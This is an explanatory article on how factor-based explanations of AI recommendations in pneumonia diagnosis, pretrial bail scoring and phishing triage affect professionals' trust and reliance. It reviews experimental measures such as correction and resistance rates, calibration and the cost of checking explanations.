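# Opaque and factor-based explanations of AI recommendations in medicine, law and cybersecurity

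## Opaque and factor-based recommendations

Doctors, judges and security analysts now work with software that recommends conclusions about individual cases. Some systems give an opaque recommendation, which is a verdict, score or probability without the considerations behind it. Others add a factor-based explanation, which names the particular facts or features that count for or against the recommendation. These factors may be presented as points, in a marked-up image or in ordinary sentences.

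The usual argument for factor-based explanations is that professionals can check the factors against the case, and will therefore follow good advice and reject bad advice. In experiments, explanations often raise people's trust in a system and their average accuracy, but help them reject wrong advice only under particular conditions.

### An X-ray, a bail hearing and a reported email

Suppose a 71-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and shortness of breath, and software reads his chest X-ray. An opaque recommendation would show only "pneumonia likely". A factor-based one would also outline a patch of consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid) in the lower right lung. It would list a temperature of 38.4 °C and a raised C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, as evidence for pneumonia, and a normal white-cell count as evidence against it. Some products on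 the market do part of this. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) studied one that draws a contour map over eight kinds of lesion and prints a percentage score for each.

Radiologists write the formal report on an X-ray, but clinicians in emergency rooms and outpatient clinics often read it themselves first. These readings are quick. The 11 radiologists in the study by Shin and colleagues averaged 14.8 seconds per X-ray without the software and 13.3 seconds with it.

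First diagnoses are often wrong. In *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department*, Simon, Fuge and colleagues (2026) checked the discharge diagnoses of 1,385 patients whom residents at a German university hospital had diagnosed with pneumonia. The diagnosis was still pneumonia for 663 of them, or 48% (the abstract gives 52%, which is the share whose diagnosis had changed). That hospital sees unusually complicated patients, and the rate also depends heavily on how error is defined. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* reports inappropriate diagnosis in 12% of 17,290 patients at 48 Michigan hospitals. A false diagnosis can mean needless antibiotics, with their side effects, while the real disease goes untreated. A missed pneumonia delays antibiotics, and *Delayed diagnosis of pneumonia in the emergency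 department* cites evidence that delay may worsen outcomes. The diagnosis is usually firmer by discharge, but by then the emergency doctor has moved on to other patients and may learn it only by looking up the record or hearing from a colleague.

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may receive scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool in use in a number of US jurisdictions. Take a 21-year-old whom police have arrested for a non-violent offence. He already has a charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date in the past two years, and nothing else on his record. The bare verdict is 4 out of 6 for failure to appear and 5 out of 6 for new arrest. With factors, the judge also sees where the points came from, using the weights in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020):

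| Fact about the defendant | Points: failure to appear | Points: new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 |
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Scaled score, from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

A third score, for new violent arrest, produces only a flag, and this defendant does not trigger it. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works*, a locally written policy then matches the scores to conditions of release, and the judge keeps discretion over the outcome.

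Bail decisions may fall to a judge, a magistrate, a hearing officer or a justice of the peace, and they are often quick. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) describes mass hearings in Harris County, Texas, where up to 45 arrestees each got one or two minutes by video. In four Illinois counties, Stemen and Griffin found in *Some Observations* that the median hearing lasted 4 to 7 minutes after a 2023 reform, and 10 to 30 minutes where the prosecution sought detention. Human decisions, like those of software, can also be opaque. Before the reform, judges in those counties announced between 49% and 88% of bond decisions without giving any reasons.

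Defendants who are detained can lose a job or a home, and Smith cites research finding that detention makes a guilty plea 25% more likely for reasons unrelated to guilt. A mistaken release can lead to a missed hearing or a new crime. Judges can learn of a mistaken release but not of a mistaken detention, because the jail brings detained defendants to court and nobody finds out whether they would have come on their own. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) examined 90,732 Pennsylvania cases. Only 0.01% of the defendants held without bail failed to appear, typically because they had escaped or died, so their records contain almost no evidence on whether detention was necessary.

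The third setting is a company's security team. Employees report suspicious emails, and an analyst decides which are real attacks. This task is called alert triage, and Microsoft sells an AI agent that helps with it. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes an experiment with 167 analysts, some of whom saw the agent's verdict as a single line, "Agent Verdict = Malicious", with its reasons in a separate file. One file described a fake notice from the document-signing service DocuSign, a link to an illegitimate domain and urgent wording. It also listed evidence against an attack, a business context that looked genuine, but described this as probable camouflage.

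A large company can receive hundreds or thousands of these reports a week, and in Bono's random sample fewer than 12% were malicious. Analysts spent roughly two minutes on each email (the paper labels its times as seconds, but the totals for a queue of 25 make sense only as minutes). A false alarm wastes time, but a missed attack may let an intruder in, so Bono's pay scheme gave four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one. Feedback is incomplete. Microsoft's documentation describes a deployed agent that closes apparent false alarms itself and leaves apparent threats open for an analyst, so an attack that the agent closes by mistake may go unnoticed until the damage is discovered.

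### Two sources of opacity

Recommendations are opaque either because nobody can interpret the model or because somebody is withholding information they could disclose. The X-ray software is an example of the first kind. A deep neural network, the usual basis of such tools, turns pixels into a score through a very large number of numerical weights, which would mean nothing to a radiologist or even to the engineers who trained the network. *Data over dialogue* (2025) credits Jenna Burrell with the term "cognitive mismatch" for this. Burrell distinguishes it from concealment and from the milder case in which specialists can understand a model but its user lacks the training.

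Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, focus on withholding information, which they call deliberate opacity. Organisations defend it by arguing that disclosure would reveal trade secrets to competitors or let people "game" the system by changing whatever it measures. They can make either argument honestly, but it can also protect a system that is biased or simply poor. Cofone and Strandburg hold that gaming is a serious threat only when four conditions are met: the system measures its real target loosely, people can change the feature in question, the change is easy, and it improves the score without improving the person's true eligibility. A defendant cannot change his age or his criminal record, so publishing the PSA's weights gives him little to exploit. An attacker can reword a phishing email in a minute, so gaming is a greater concern there.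 But an explanation can be given to the analyst without being given to the attacker, and Cofone and Strandburg want disclosure to vary with its audience for this kind of reason.

The remedy for an opaque recommendation depends on why it is opaque. An organisation that withholds reasons can release them. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) obliges users of the tool to include the person's result on all nine factors, alongside the three scores, in every report. A court that passed on only the scores would make a fully readable tool opaque. If the model itself is unreadable, there are no stored reasons to release, so a second procedure has to construct an explanation, which may misdescribe the model. Developers can still disclose a system's objectives and the character of its training data, but that is more useful to a regulator than to a doctor reading a single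 image.

### Why a percentage is not enough

A confidence figure doesn't explain individual verdicts. Bono told the analysts who had the agent's help that its malicious verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its non-malicious verdicts about 95%, and built each queue to match. Of the five emails with a malicious verdict, four were attacks and one was harmless. From the 80% figure, an analyst can expect one of the five verdicts to be wrong but can't tell which. To find it, the analyst needs something to compare with the email itself, such as the address behind the link.

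A percentage for the individual case, like the lesion scores on an X-ray, is more informative but still gives the reader nothing to check. Two X-rays may both score 80%, one because of real consolidation and the other because the software has mistaken a fold of skin for it. If percentages are well calibrated, so that verdicts scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, a busy reader can use them to decide which cases deserve a second look, and can use factors to decide what to look at in those cases.

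Factors come in several formats. A points score, like the PSA's, adds up fixed weights for listed facts. A heatmap colours the regions of an image that most influenced the output. A feature list ranks the inputs to a prediction, often by feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the result. A counterfactual explanation states what the output would be if an input were different. If the defendant in the table had been 23, for example, he would have scored 4 for new arrest instead of 5, but without the pending charge his failure-to-appear score would still have been 4. A written rationale, like the one in the phishing agent's file, gives reasons in ordinary prose, usually generated by a language model. Legal factors are stereotyped patterns of fact that favour one side of a legal claim. In a trade secrets dispute, for example, the owner's security measures favour the owner.

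### Trust, reliance and confidence

Trust is what a person believes or reports about a system's reliability, while reliance is whether the person follows or overrides its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that the two can differ, since someone may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway, or trust it highly without ever assessing its advice. Analysts' praise for an agent in a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what they do with its verdicts.

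People over-rely on AI when they follow wrong advice and under-rely on it when they override correct advice. For example, a resident might start antibiotics on the software's advice when the patient has heart failure, or dismiss a correct warning and send a patient with pneumonia home. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of both problems in medicine. Novices tend to over-rely because they are worse at spotting errors, while experts may under-rely.

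Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires judging in each case whether the advice is good. Average accuracy can hide a complete failure to do this. An analyst who copied all 25 of the agent's verdicts in Bono's queue would have got 23 right without exercising any judgement. There is also less direct evidence on working professionals than the number of papers suggests. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices.

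Confidence also differs from appropriate confidence, which rises when a diagnosis is right and falls when it is wrong. If heatmaps had made every resident in the German study more confident, confidence would have risen equally for the 663 patients whose diagnosis held up and the 722 whose diagnosis did not. Demand for explanations doesn't show that they help either. A hospital panel that Bjelogrlic and colleagues convened in Geneva wanted more transparency when the AI's role seemed riskier, but this finding concerns what people require before they accept a system. The researchers call for randomised trials to test whether meeting that demand benefits patients.

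### Plausible, faithful and correct

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to its reader, faithful if it describes what produced the system's output, and correct if what it says about the case is true. It can have any of these properties without the others, as the phishing agent example shows.

Bono wanted to see how analysts handled the agent's mistakes, but the agent had made none on the 93 emails, so Bono created some. For one malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365, Bono changed the verdict to non-malicious and attached the justification the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 message, making sure that no detail obviously clashed. The justification was plausible, but it was unfaithful because the agent had written it about a different email, and its main assurance was false.

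Suppose the agent flags the DocuSign notice because the sender's address resembles addresses from earlier attacks, but then writes that the link leads to an illegitimate domain. The analyst can confirm that this statement is true, but it played no part in the verdict. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) quotes an expert who similarly distinguishes between generative AI saying something false and adding something true that was not in the original classification. Confirming the link helps the analyst assess this email, but not predict how the agent will behave on the next one.

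An explanation can also be faithful but incorrect. The agent might flag a harmless newsletter because a faulty lookup showed that its domain was registered yesterday, and give that date as its reason. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a wrong prediction may come with a faithful account of the reasoning behind it. Because the agent's explanation includes the date, the analyst can look up the domain's real age and find the mistake, which a smoother explanation without the date would have hidden.

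Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation whose terminology convinces a layperson but whose flaws are obvious to a doctor. Expertise helps less in judging faithfulness, because a doctor can know that a stated reason is medically sound without knowing whether the model used it. In tests of clinical language models, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19.2% of the symptoms and 31.8% of the anatomical findings the models cited had driven their answers.

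Even an explanation with all three properties may give weak support to its verdict. The fever and raised C-reactive protein in the X-ray example are sensible to cite, and both were associated with confirmed pneumonia in the patients Simon and colleagues studied. But the median temperature was 37.1 °C in confirmed cases and 36.8 °C in the rest, and a statistical model using both measurements had very little explanatory power (Nagelkerke R² of 0.05, where 1 is perfect). A doctor who verifies the fever may therefore still know little about whether the patient has pneumonia.

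## How appropriate reliance is measured

To find out whether advice changed someone's mind, a researcher needs to know what the person thought before seeing it. In the usual experiment, a participant therefore judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final judgement. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design.

Researchers also make sure that some of the advice is wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from software that was right 86% of the time. The software would have misjudged about two of 16 randomly chosen reviews, too few to learn much from, so the researchers picked 16 reviews of which it had misjudged eight. Half the participants saw only the software's verdict on each review, while the others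 also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it most.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people over-rely less when they have to make their own judgement before seeing the advice. A three-step experiment, which asks for this first judgement, may therefore underestimate over-reliance in a clinic where the software's recommendation is on the screen from the start.

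### Correction and resistance

If each judgement is simply right or wrong, there are eight possible sequences of first judgement, advice and final judgement. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the advice agrees with the first judgement. Someone who thinks a review is fake, hears that it is fake and answers "fake" may be relying on the AI or on themselves, and the answers don't reveal which. The four remaining sequences give two rates:

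- The correction rate is the share of a person's initial errors that the person corrects when the advice is right. Schemmer and colleagues call it relative AI reliance.
- The resistance rate is the share of a person's initially correct answers that the person keeps when the advice is wrong. They call it relative self-reliance.

A person who always follows the AI has a correction rate of 100% and a resistance rate of 0%, and a person who never follows it has the reverse. Neither rate is informative without the other. Many studies instead report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but Raees and Papangelis point out that these figures don't reflect whether the advice was right.

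In the hotel experiment, highlighting raised the correction rate from 30% to 39%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The resistance rate fell from 72% to 69%, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants weren't simply following the AI more often, since that would have lowered resistance significantly. But the experiment was too small to rule out a fall in resistance of about ten percentage points.

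### An example with 100 cases

Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 X-rays shows pneumonia, first alone and then after seeing an AI's verdict. The doctor never changes a judgement that matches the AI's. The numbers below are invented.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Doctor right at the end, verdict only | Doctor right at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 50 |
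| Only the AI | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 78 |

Explanations raise accuracy from 75% to 78%. The correction rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the resistance rate falls from 70% to 40%. Accuracy alone would make this look like a success, although the doctor now usually follows wrong advice that contradicts a correct first judgement.

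The gain depends on the mix of cases. If A is the number of cases that only the AI gets right and D the number that only the doctor gets right, explanations add 0.2 × A correct answers and remove 0.3 × D. They therefore help only when A is more than 1.5 times D. In the table, A is 30 and D is 10, so explanations help. If A were 24 and D were 16, accuracy would be 75.6% with or without explanations. If both were 20, explanations would reduce accuracy from 76% to 74%. At the break-even point, the AI alone is 74% accurate and the doctor alone 66%, so explanations can fail to improve accuracy even when the AI outperforms its users.

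Real mixes of cases can be close to that point. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of people using AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and predicting rearrest. Only the AI was right in 21% of cases and only the person in 13%, a ratio of about 1.6. If explanations changed the two reliance rates by as much as in the example, average accuracy in these datasets would rise by 0.3 percentage points.

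*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports the same trade-off in an experiment. Explanations that included examples produced a higher correction rate than feature-based ones, but a lower resistance rate than no explanation.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally. In the table, explanations lead to six more corrections and three more abandoned correct judgements. If each abandoned judgement does more than twice the harm that each correction prevents, the explanations cause net harm even though they raise accuracy. This could happen if, for example, an abandoned judgement usually means a missed pneumonia.

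### Following more advice or choosing it better

Explanations can raise accuracy by making people follow a good system more often, without helping them choose which advice to follow. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the two effects by comparing a person's score with the best score possible for someone who followed the AI equally often but picked the right occasions.

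In the example, the doctor and the AI disagree in 40 cases. A doctor who chose perfectly would adopt the AI's verdict in 30 of them and finish with 90% accuracy. Without explanations, the doctor adopts 21 verdicts, of which 18 are right, and falls 15 points short of 90%. If all 21 had been right, accuracy would have been 81%, so nine of the 15 points are lost by following the AI too rarely and six by following it in the wrong cases. With explanations, the doctor adopts 30 verdicts, the ideal number, and the whole shortfall of 12 points comes from choosing the wrong ones. Explanations therefore eliminate the loss from following the AI too rarely but double the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

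Perfect choice is an unrealistic benchmark because people have no way to detect some AI errors. Guo and colleagues instead use the best performance an ideal reasoner could achieve with the available information. If nothing in a case distinguishes good advice from bad, this reasoner always follows either the person or the AI, whichever is more accurate on average. In the example, it would follow the AI every time and score 80%, which is higher than the doctor's score in both conditions. The ordinary definition would still count this as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong.

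Berger and colleagues make a similar separation with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell a signal, in this case correct advice, from noise. Their index of discrimination, d′, is zero for someone who adopts right and wrong advice equally often. In the example, it falls from 0.78 to 0.59 when the doctor gets explanations. Four of their datasets included explained advice, in 16 versions altogether, and they found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination.

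A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people don't get better at judging advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the study found no sign that they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

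### Confidence and implied accuracy

Correction and resistance rates describe decisions, but a doctor's confidence also matters because an unsure doctor may order another test. Confidence calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A doctor who is 90% sure of each of 50 diagnoses should get about 45 right, and one who gets only 35 right is overconfident. To measure calibration, researchers need to record confidence as a probability. Schemmer and colleagues used a seven-point scale, which can show whether confidence rises or falls but not whether it is justified, because a five out of seven doesn't correspond to any particular success rate.

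People can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then with the AI's answer, then with its explanation. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy was 49.8% before it and 48.8% after. Even confidence that matches accuracy on average isn't enough. A doctor who is 75% sure of every diagnosis and right about 75% of them can't use that confidence to tell which ones to check again. For studies of explanations, the most useful comparison is between confidence after right advice and confidence after wrong advice.

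Changes in belief also show how accurate a person thinks the AI is. Suppose a doctor thinks pneumonia is 40% likely, learns that the AI has diagnosed it, and moves to 80%. The doctor's odds have risen sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, a diagnosis from a system with accuracy μ should multiply the odds by μ/(1 − μ), provided the system is equally accurate for patients with and without the disease. Setting this equal to six gives an implied accuracy of μ = 6/7, or about 86%. If the AI is actually right 75% of the time, the odds should only have tripled, taking the doctor to 67%.

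*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure to questions with five possible answers, for an experiment with medical students in Wuhan. If there are n options and errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the multiplier becomes (n − 1)μ/(1 − μ).

Implied accuracy can differ from what people say they believe. In the experiment from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), giving participants information about an AI's accuracy improved some of their stated beliefs about it, but they revised their judgements in much the same way as participants without the information.

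The measure has a weakness when the AI explains its advice. If an explanation points out a shadow that the doctor missed, the doctor has good reason to change their mind more, but the formula attributes the whole change to trust in the AI. Guo and colleagues observe that an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from an explanation, because it is derived from the case and the AI's verdict, which the reasoner already has. But real doctors overlook things, so a high implied accuracy is better evidence of misplaced trust when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

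### Trust ratings, time saved and preferences

Calibration compares what people believe about a system with how well it performs, and a trust questionnaire measures only the belief. An average trust score of six out of seven may be too high for one system and too low for another. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a scale of trust and belief accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's advice, but it didn't measure whether the advice they followed was correct. In the hotel experiment, trust was nearly the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of seven), even though their correction rates differed by nine points. Researchers who give trust scales to security analysts face the same limitation.

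Ventura and colleagues showed 418 members of the British public an AI's verdicts on skin lesions, with explanations, and compared their trust with the AI's performance on the cases they had seen. Participants had difficulty distinguishing their trust in a verdict from its trustworthiness or its likely accuracy, so a questionnaire with a separate item for each may still largely measure one general impression.

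Time is similarly ambiguous. The quickest way to use an AI is to copy its advice, so a doctor who finishes sooner may have checked the advice efficiently or not at all. The radiologists who saved 1.5 seconds per X-ray could have done either. Some studies don't time participants. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a questionnaire item on whether a system with explanations *would* help the respondent finish sooner.

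Stated preferences are even further from decisions. The Geneva panel convened by Bjelogrlic and colleagues rated the transparency it required but made no diagnoses, so its ratings could not show whether transparency would improve diagnosis. *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis* (2026) overlooks this difference. It surveyed 30 students, 17 of them in medicine, and treated their belief that explainable AI can reduce errors as confirming a hypothesis about safety.

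### A checklist for experiments

Five features of an experiment's design largely determine how much it can show about explanations. The hotel experiment has three of them.

| Feature | Why it matters | Hotel experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A group that sees only the verdict | Without one, the explanation gets credit for the verdict's effect | Yes |
| Wrong advice, with separate results for it | Average accuracy can hide a fall in resistance | Yes, 8 of 16 verdicts |
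| Equal AI accuracy in every group | Better advice could account for better decisions | Yes, 50% in both |
| Professionals judging cases in their own field | They may spot errors that novices can't | No, online recruits |
| Initial accuracy well above chance | People who are guessing have little knowledge for bad advice to override | Barely, 54% to 56% where guessing gives 50% |

An experiment in which half the AI's verdicts are wrong measures resistance more precisely than one with few errors, but its average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in a workplace where the AI errs once in ten cases. A reader can apply the two rates to the workplace's own mix of right and wrong advice, as in the 100-case example, but the rates may change with that mix. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that the accuracy people observe often influences their reliance more than the accuracy they are told about,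 and people who rarely see the AI fail may stop checking it.

When people's initial accuracy is low, almost any explanation can look good. In another set of hotel reviews, which Berger and colleagues included in their pool, people were right 51% of the time on their own and the AI was right 87% of the time. Anything that led them to follow the AI more often, even an explanation with no useful content, would probably have made them more accurate.

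## Why seeing the factors should help, and when it should not

To tell good advice from bad by checking its factors, a reader has to complete four steps, and can fail at any of them.

| Step | What it requires | How it could fail with a chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| See the grounds | Specific factors, and a doctor who reads them | The software cites only "abnormal texture" |
| Compare them with the case | Access to the case, relevant knowledge and time | The doctor can't tell consolidation from a fold of skin |
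| Find errors or omissions | Wrong verdicts that leave traces in their explanations | The fever and the shadow are real, but the cause is a blood clot in the lung |
| Adjust confidence | A sense of how often right and wrong verdicts come with flaws | The doctor finds one wrong detail and dismisses a correct diagnosis |

Comparing an AI's factors with the case can require specialist knowledge as well as fact-checking. Khanna and colleagues gave medical students the case of a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack, for whom the AI rated atorvastatin 70% likely to be the right drug and fenofibrate 30%. Its explanation cited an LDL cholesterol of 2.9, against a target below 1.8, and triglycerides (another blood fat) of 5.9, against a recommended limit of 1.7. A student can confirm both numbers in seconds, but the LDL level favours atorvastatin and the triglyceride level favours fenofibrate.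 The choice depends on the AI's further claim that very high-risk patients like this one should get a statin, such as atorvastatin, first, and only someone who knows the treatment rules can judge that claim.

Omissions are harder to find than errors because nothing on the screen points to them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a film review that an AI wrongly classifies as positive. The reviewer praises the special effects in the opening lines, so highlighting that passage would look reassuring. But the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, and a reader who checks only the highlighted words will miss that.

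### How much a flaw should change confidence

Suppose an AI's advice is right 80% of the time. A reader finds a flaw in half of the explanations for wrong advice and in 5% of those for right advice. Bayes' rule then gives the following results for 100 verdicts:

| What the reader finds | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw | 4 | 10 | 4 in 14, or 29% |
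| No flaw | 76 | 10 | 76 in 86, or 88% |
| All verdicts | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A flaw in the explanation should therefore change the reader's mind, while a clean explanation should raise the reader's confidence by only eight points, since half the wrong verdicts also have clean explanations. If there are only two possible verdicts and the reader reverses every flawed one, accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, because the reader corrects ten errors and abandons four correct answers per 100 cases. The gain is smaller with more than two options, because a reader who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

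How much a flaw should lower a reader's confidence depends on how much more common flaws are with wrong advice than with right advice. Here they are ten times as common, so finding one cuts the odds that the advice is right from 4:1 to 0.4:1. A stricter reader might find flaws in 50% of the explanations for wrong advice but also in 20% of those for right advice. After finding a flaw, this reader should still be 62% confident in the advice and usually follow it.

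A flawed explanation is also less likely to mean a wrong verdict when the system is more accurate. Bono's phishing agent was right in about 95% of its non-malicious verdicts. With the original flaw rates, a flawed explanation would reduce an analyst's confidence in such a verdict to 66%, and an analyst who reversed every verdict with a flawed explanation would make more mistakes than one who accepted them all. The analyst might still want to investigate, since a 34% chance of an attack is serious when a missed attack does much more harm than a false alarm.

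If the reader finds flaws equally often in explanations for right and wrong advice, their confidence in the advice should stay at 80% whether or not they find one. Moving from 80% to 90% because an explanation is well written is justified only if good writing is 2.25 times as common with right advice as with wrong advice.

### When right and wrong advice sound equally good

People who are unsure of an answer often hesitate or hedge when they explain it, which gives the listener a clue. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's explanation gives no such clue, because the model writes it from what it has observed about the case and has no separate access to the truth. They express this as Pr(*e* | *x*, *θ*) = Pr(*e* | *x*), where *e* is the explanation, *x* the recommendation and *θ* the correct answer. This means that once the reader knows what the AI recommends, the explanation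 adds no information about whether the recommendation is right.

Readers may treat a well-written explanation as evidence for the recommendation even when it is not. In the model that Khanna and colleagues propose, readers inflate their belief in the recommendation by a weight of exp(*λq*), where *q* is the quality of the explanation and *λ* is how strongly it sways the reader. Good prose has no effect if *λ* is zero, but if *λ* is positive, it makes right and wrong advice more convincing by the same factor. The medical students in their experiment revised their beliefs as if the explained AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong, although its true accuracy was 73%.

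The equation probably doesn't hold for everything in an explanation. To justify the wrong drug, a model may have to misstate a laboratory value or leave out an inconvenient one, and a knowledgeable reader could notice. Explanations for wrong advice can therefore be as fluent as those for right advice but more flawed, and readers may respond to the fluency and overlook the flaws.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who worked in teams with AI systems during a tournament. On some questions, each team gave its own answer, saw the answers and explanations of two systems, and then chose a final answer. Coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question were signs that a system was correct, but players trusted quotations and surface similarity. Still, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon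 wrong answers 12% more often, which suggests that specific details in an explanation can help people who know the subject.

### Explanations as signs of competence and as anchors

An explanation can raise confidence before anyone has checked it. Being able to give reasons is often a sign of competence in people, and readers may assume the same of software. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, in one case regardless of its quality.

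In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording of an explanation matters. They asked 320 online participants to predict either whether a person's income exceeded a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. Three groups also read its reasons, which the researchers had told it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

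Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, though this comes from an exploratory analysis and needs repeating. The extremely persuasive style increased reliance less than the neutral one did, which suggests that ordinary, reasonable-sounding prose is enough to make people rely more on the AI.

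A different problem is anchoring, where people tend to start from the first account they hear and adjust too little. If software outlines a patch in the lower right lung, a doctor may study that patch closely and only glance at the rest of the image. The doctor could then confirm every listed factor and still miss the real disease. One possible remedy is to decide before seeing the advice, but people can also anchor on their own answers. When a trivia team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI systems agreed with it, the team failed to adopt correct AI advice 64.5% of the time.

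### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance can be a choice as well as a result of biases like anchoring and misplaced trust. Checking the AI's answer takes effort and accepting it takes almost none, so people check only when the likely benefit outweighs the effort. They argue that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task unaided. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of ingredients whose calories they must also estimate.

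If this is right, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people achieved alone in a pilot. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

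On small mazes, with 10 squares to a side, highlighting didn't change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Most people could solve these mazes at a glance and didn't need a path. On mazes with 50 squares to a side, highlighting reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had also expected less over-reliance on mazes with 25 squares to a side but didn't find it.

They then replaced the highlighting with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but the reader had to trace them through the maze square by square. People over-relied more with the written directions than with the highlighting, and about as much as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

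Participants also over-relied less on the large mazes when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Bias alone wouldn't explain this, since a person who can't help trusting an explanation should do so for either amount. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

Mazes are a best case for explanations, however. Every wrong suggestion came with a path through a wall and no correct one did, so a careful reader could catch every error without rejecting any correct advice. Reasons for a diagnosis are rarely so easy to sort. With the flaw rates in the Bayes example, checking 100 explanations leads to six more correct decisions. At 30 seconds per check, that takes 50 minutes, or about eight minutes for each extra correct decision. A security team might spend that time on emails that could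 let an intruder in, but not on routine spam.

### Explanations that make an answer verifiable

Fok and Weld argue for a stricter condition, that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. A highlighted path lets someone check the solution to a maze, and a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia lets them check where Einstein was born. In both cases the answer is slow to find but quick to check.

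If people can verify answers, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images into 1,000 categories with 80% accuracy, helped by an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct answer, they can accept those and sort the remaining 90% of images alone, raising their accuracy to 82%.

Most medical and legal explanations fall far short of this, partly because a verdict is often a choice between alternatives. Fok and Weld describe a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. A path to one exit proves that the exit is reachable, but to verify that it is the nearest, the reader would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, evidence for pneumonia doesn't show that pneumonia is more likely than heart failure unless the explanation also covers heart failure.

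A mistake in the explanation doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, either. In a maze, a suggested path may cut through a wall but end at an exit that a valid path also reaches, and a doctor who finds a mistake in the explanation still has to make the diagnosis. In other cases, nobody can verify the answer when the decision is made. A judge can confirm from court records that a defendant has a pending charge and a missed court date. The records verify these inputs to the risk score, but they can't show whether the defendant will come to court next time.

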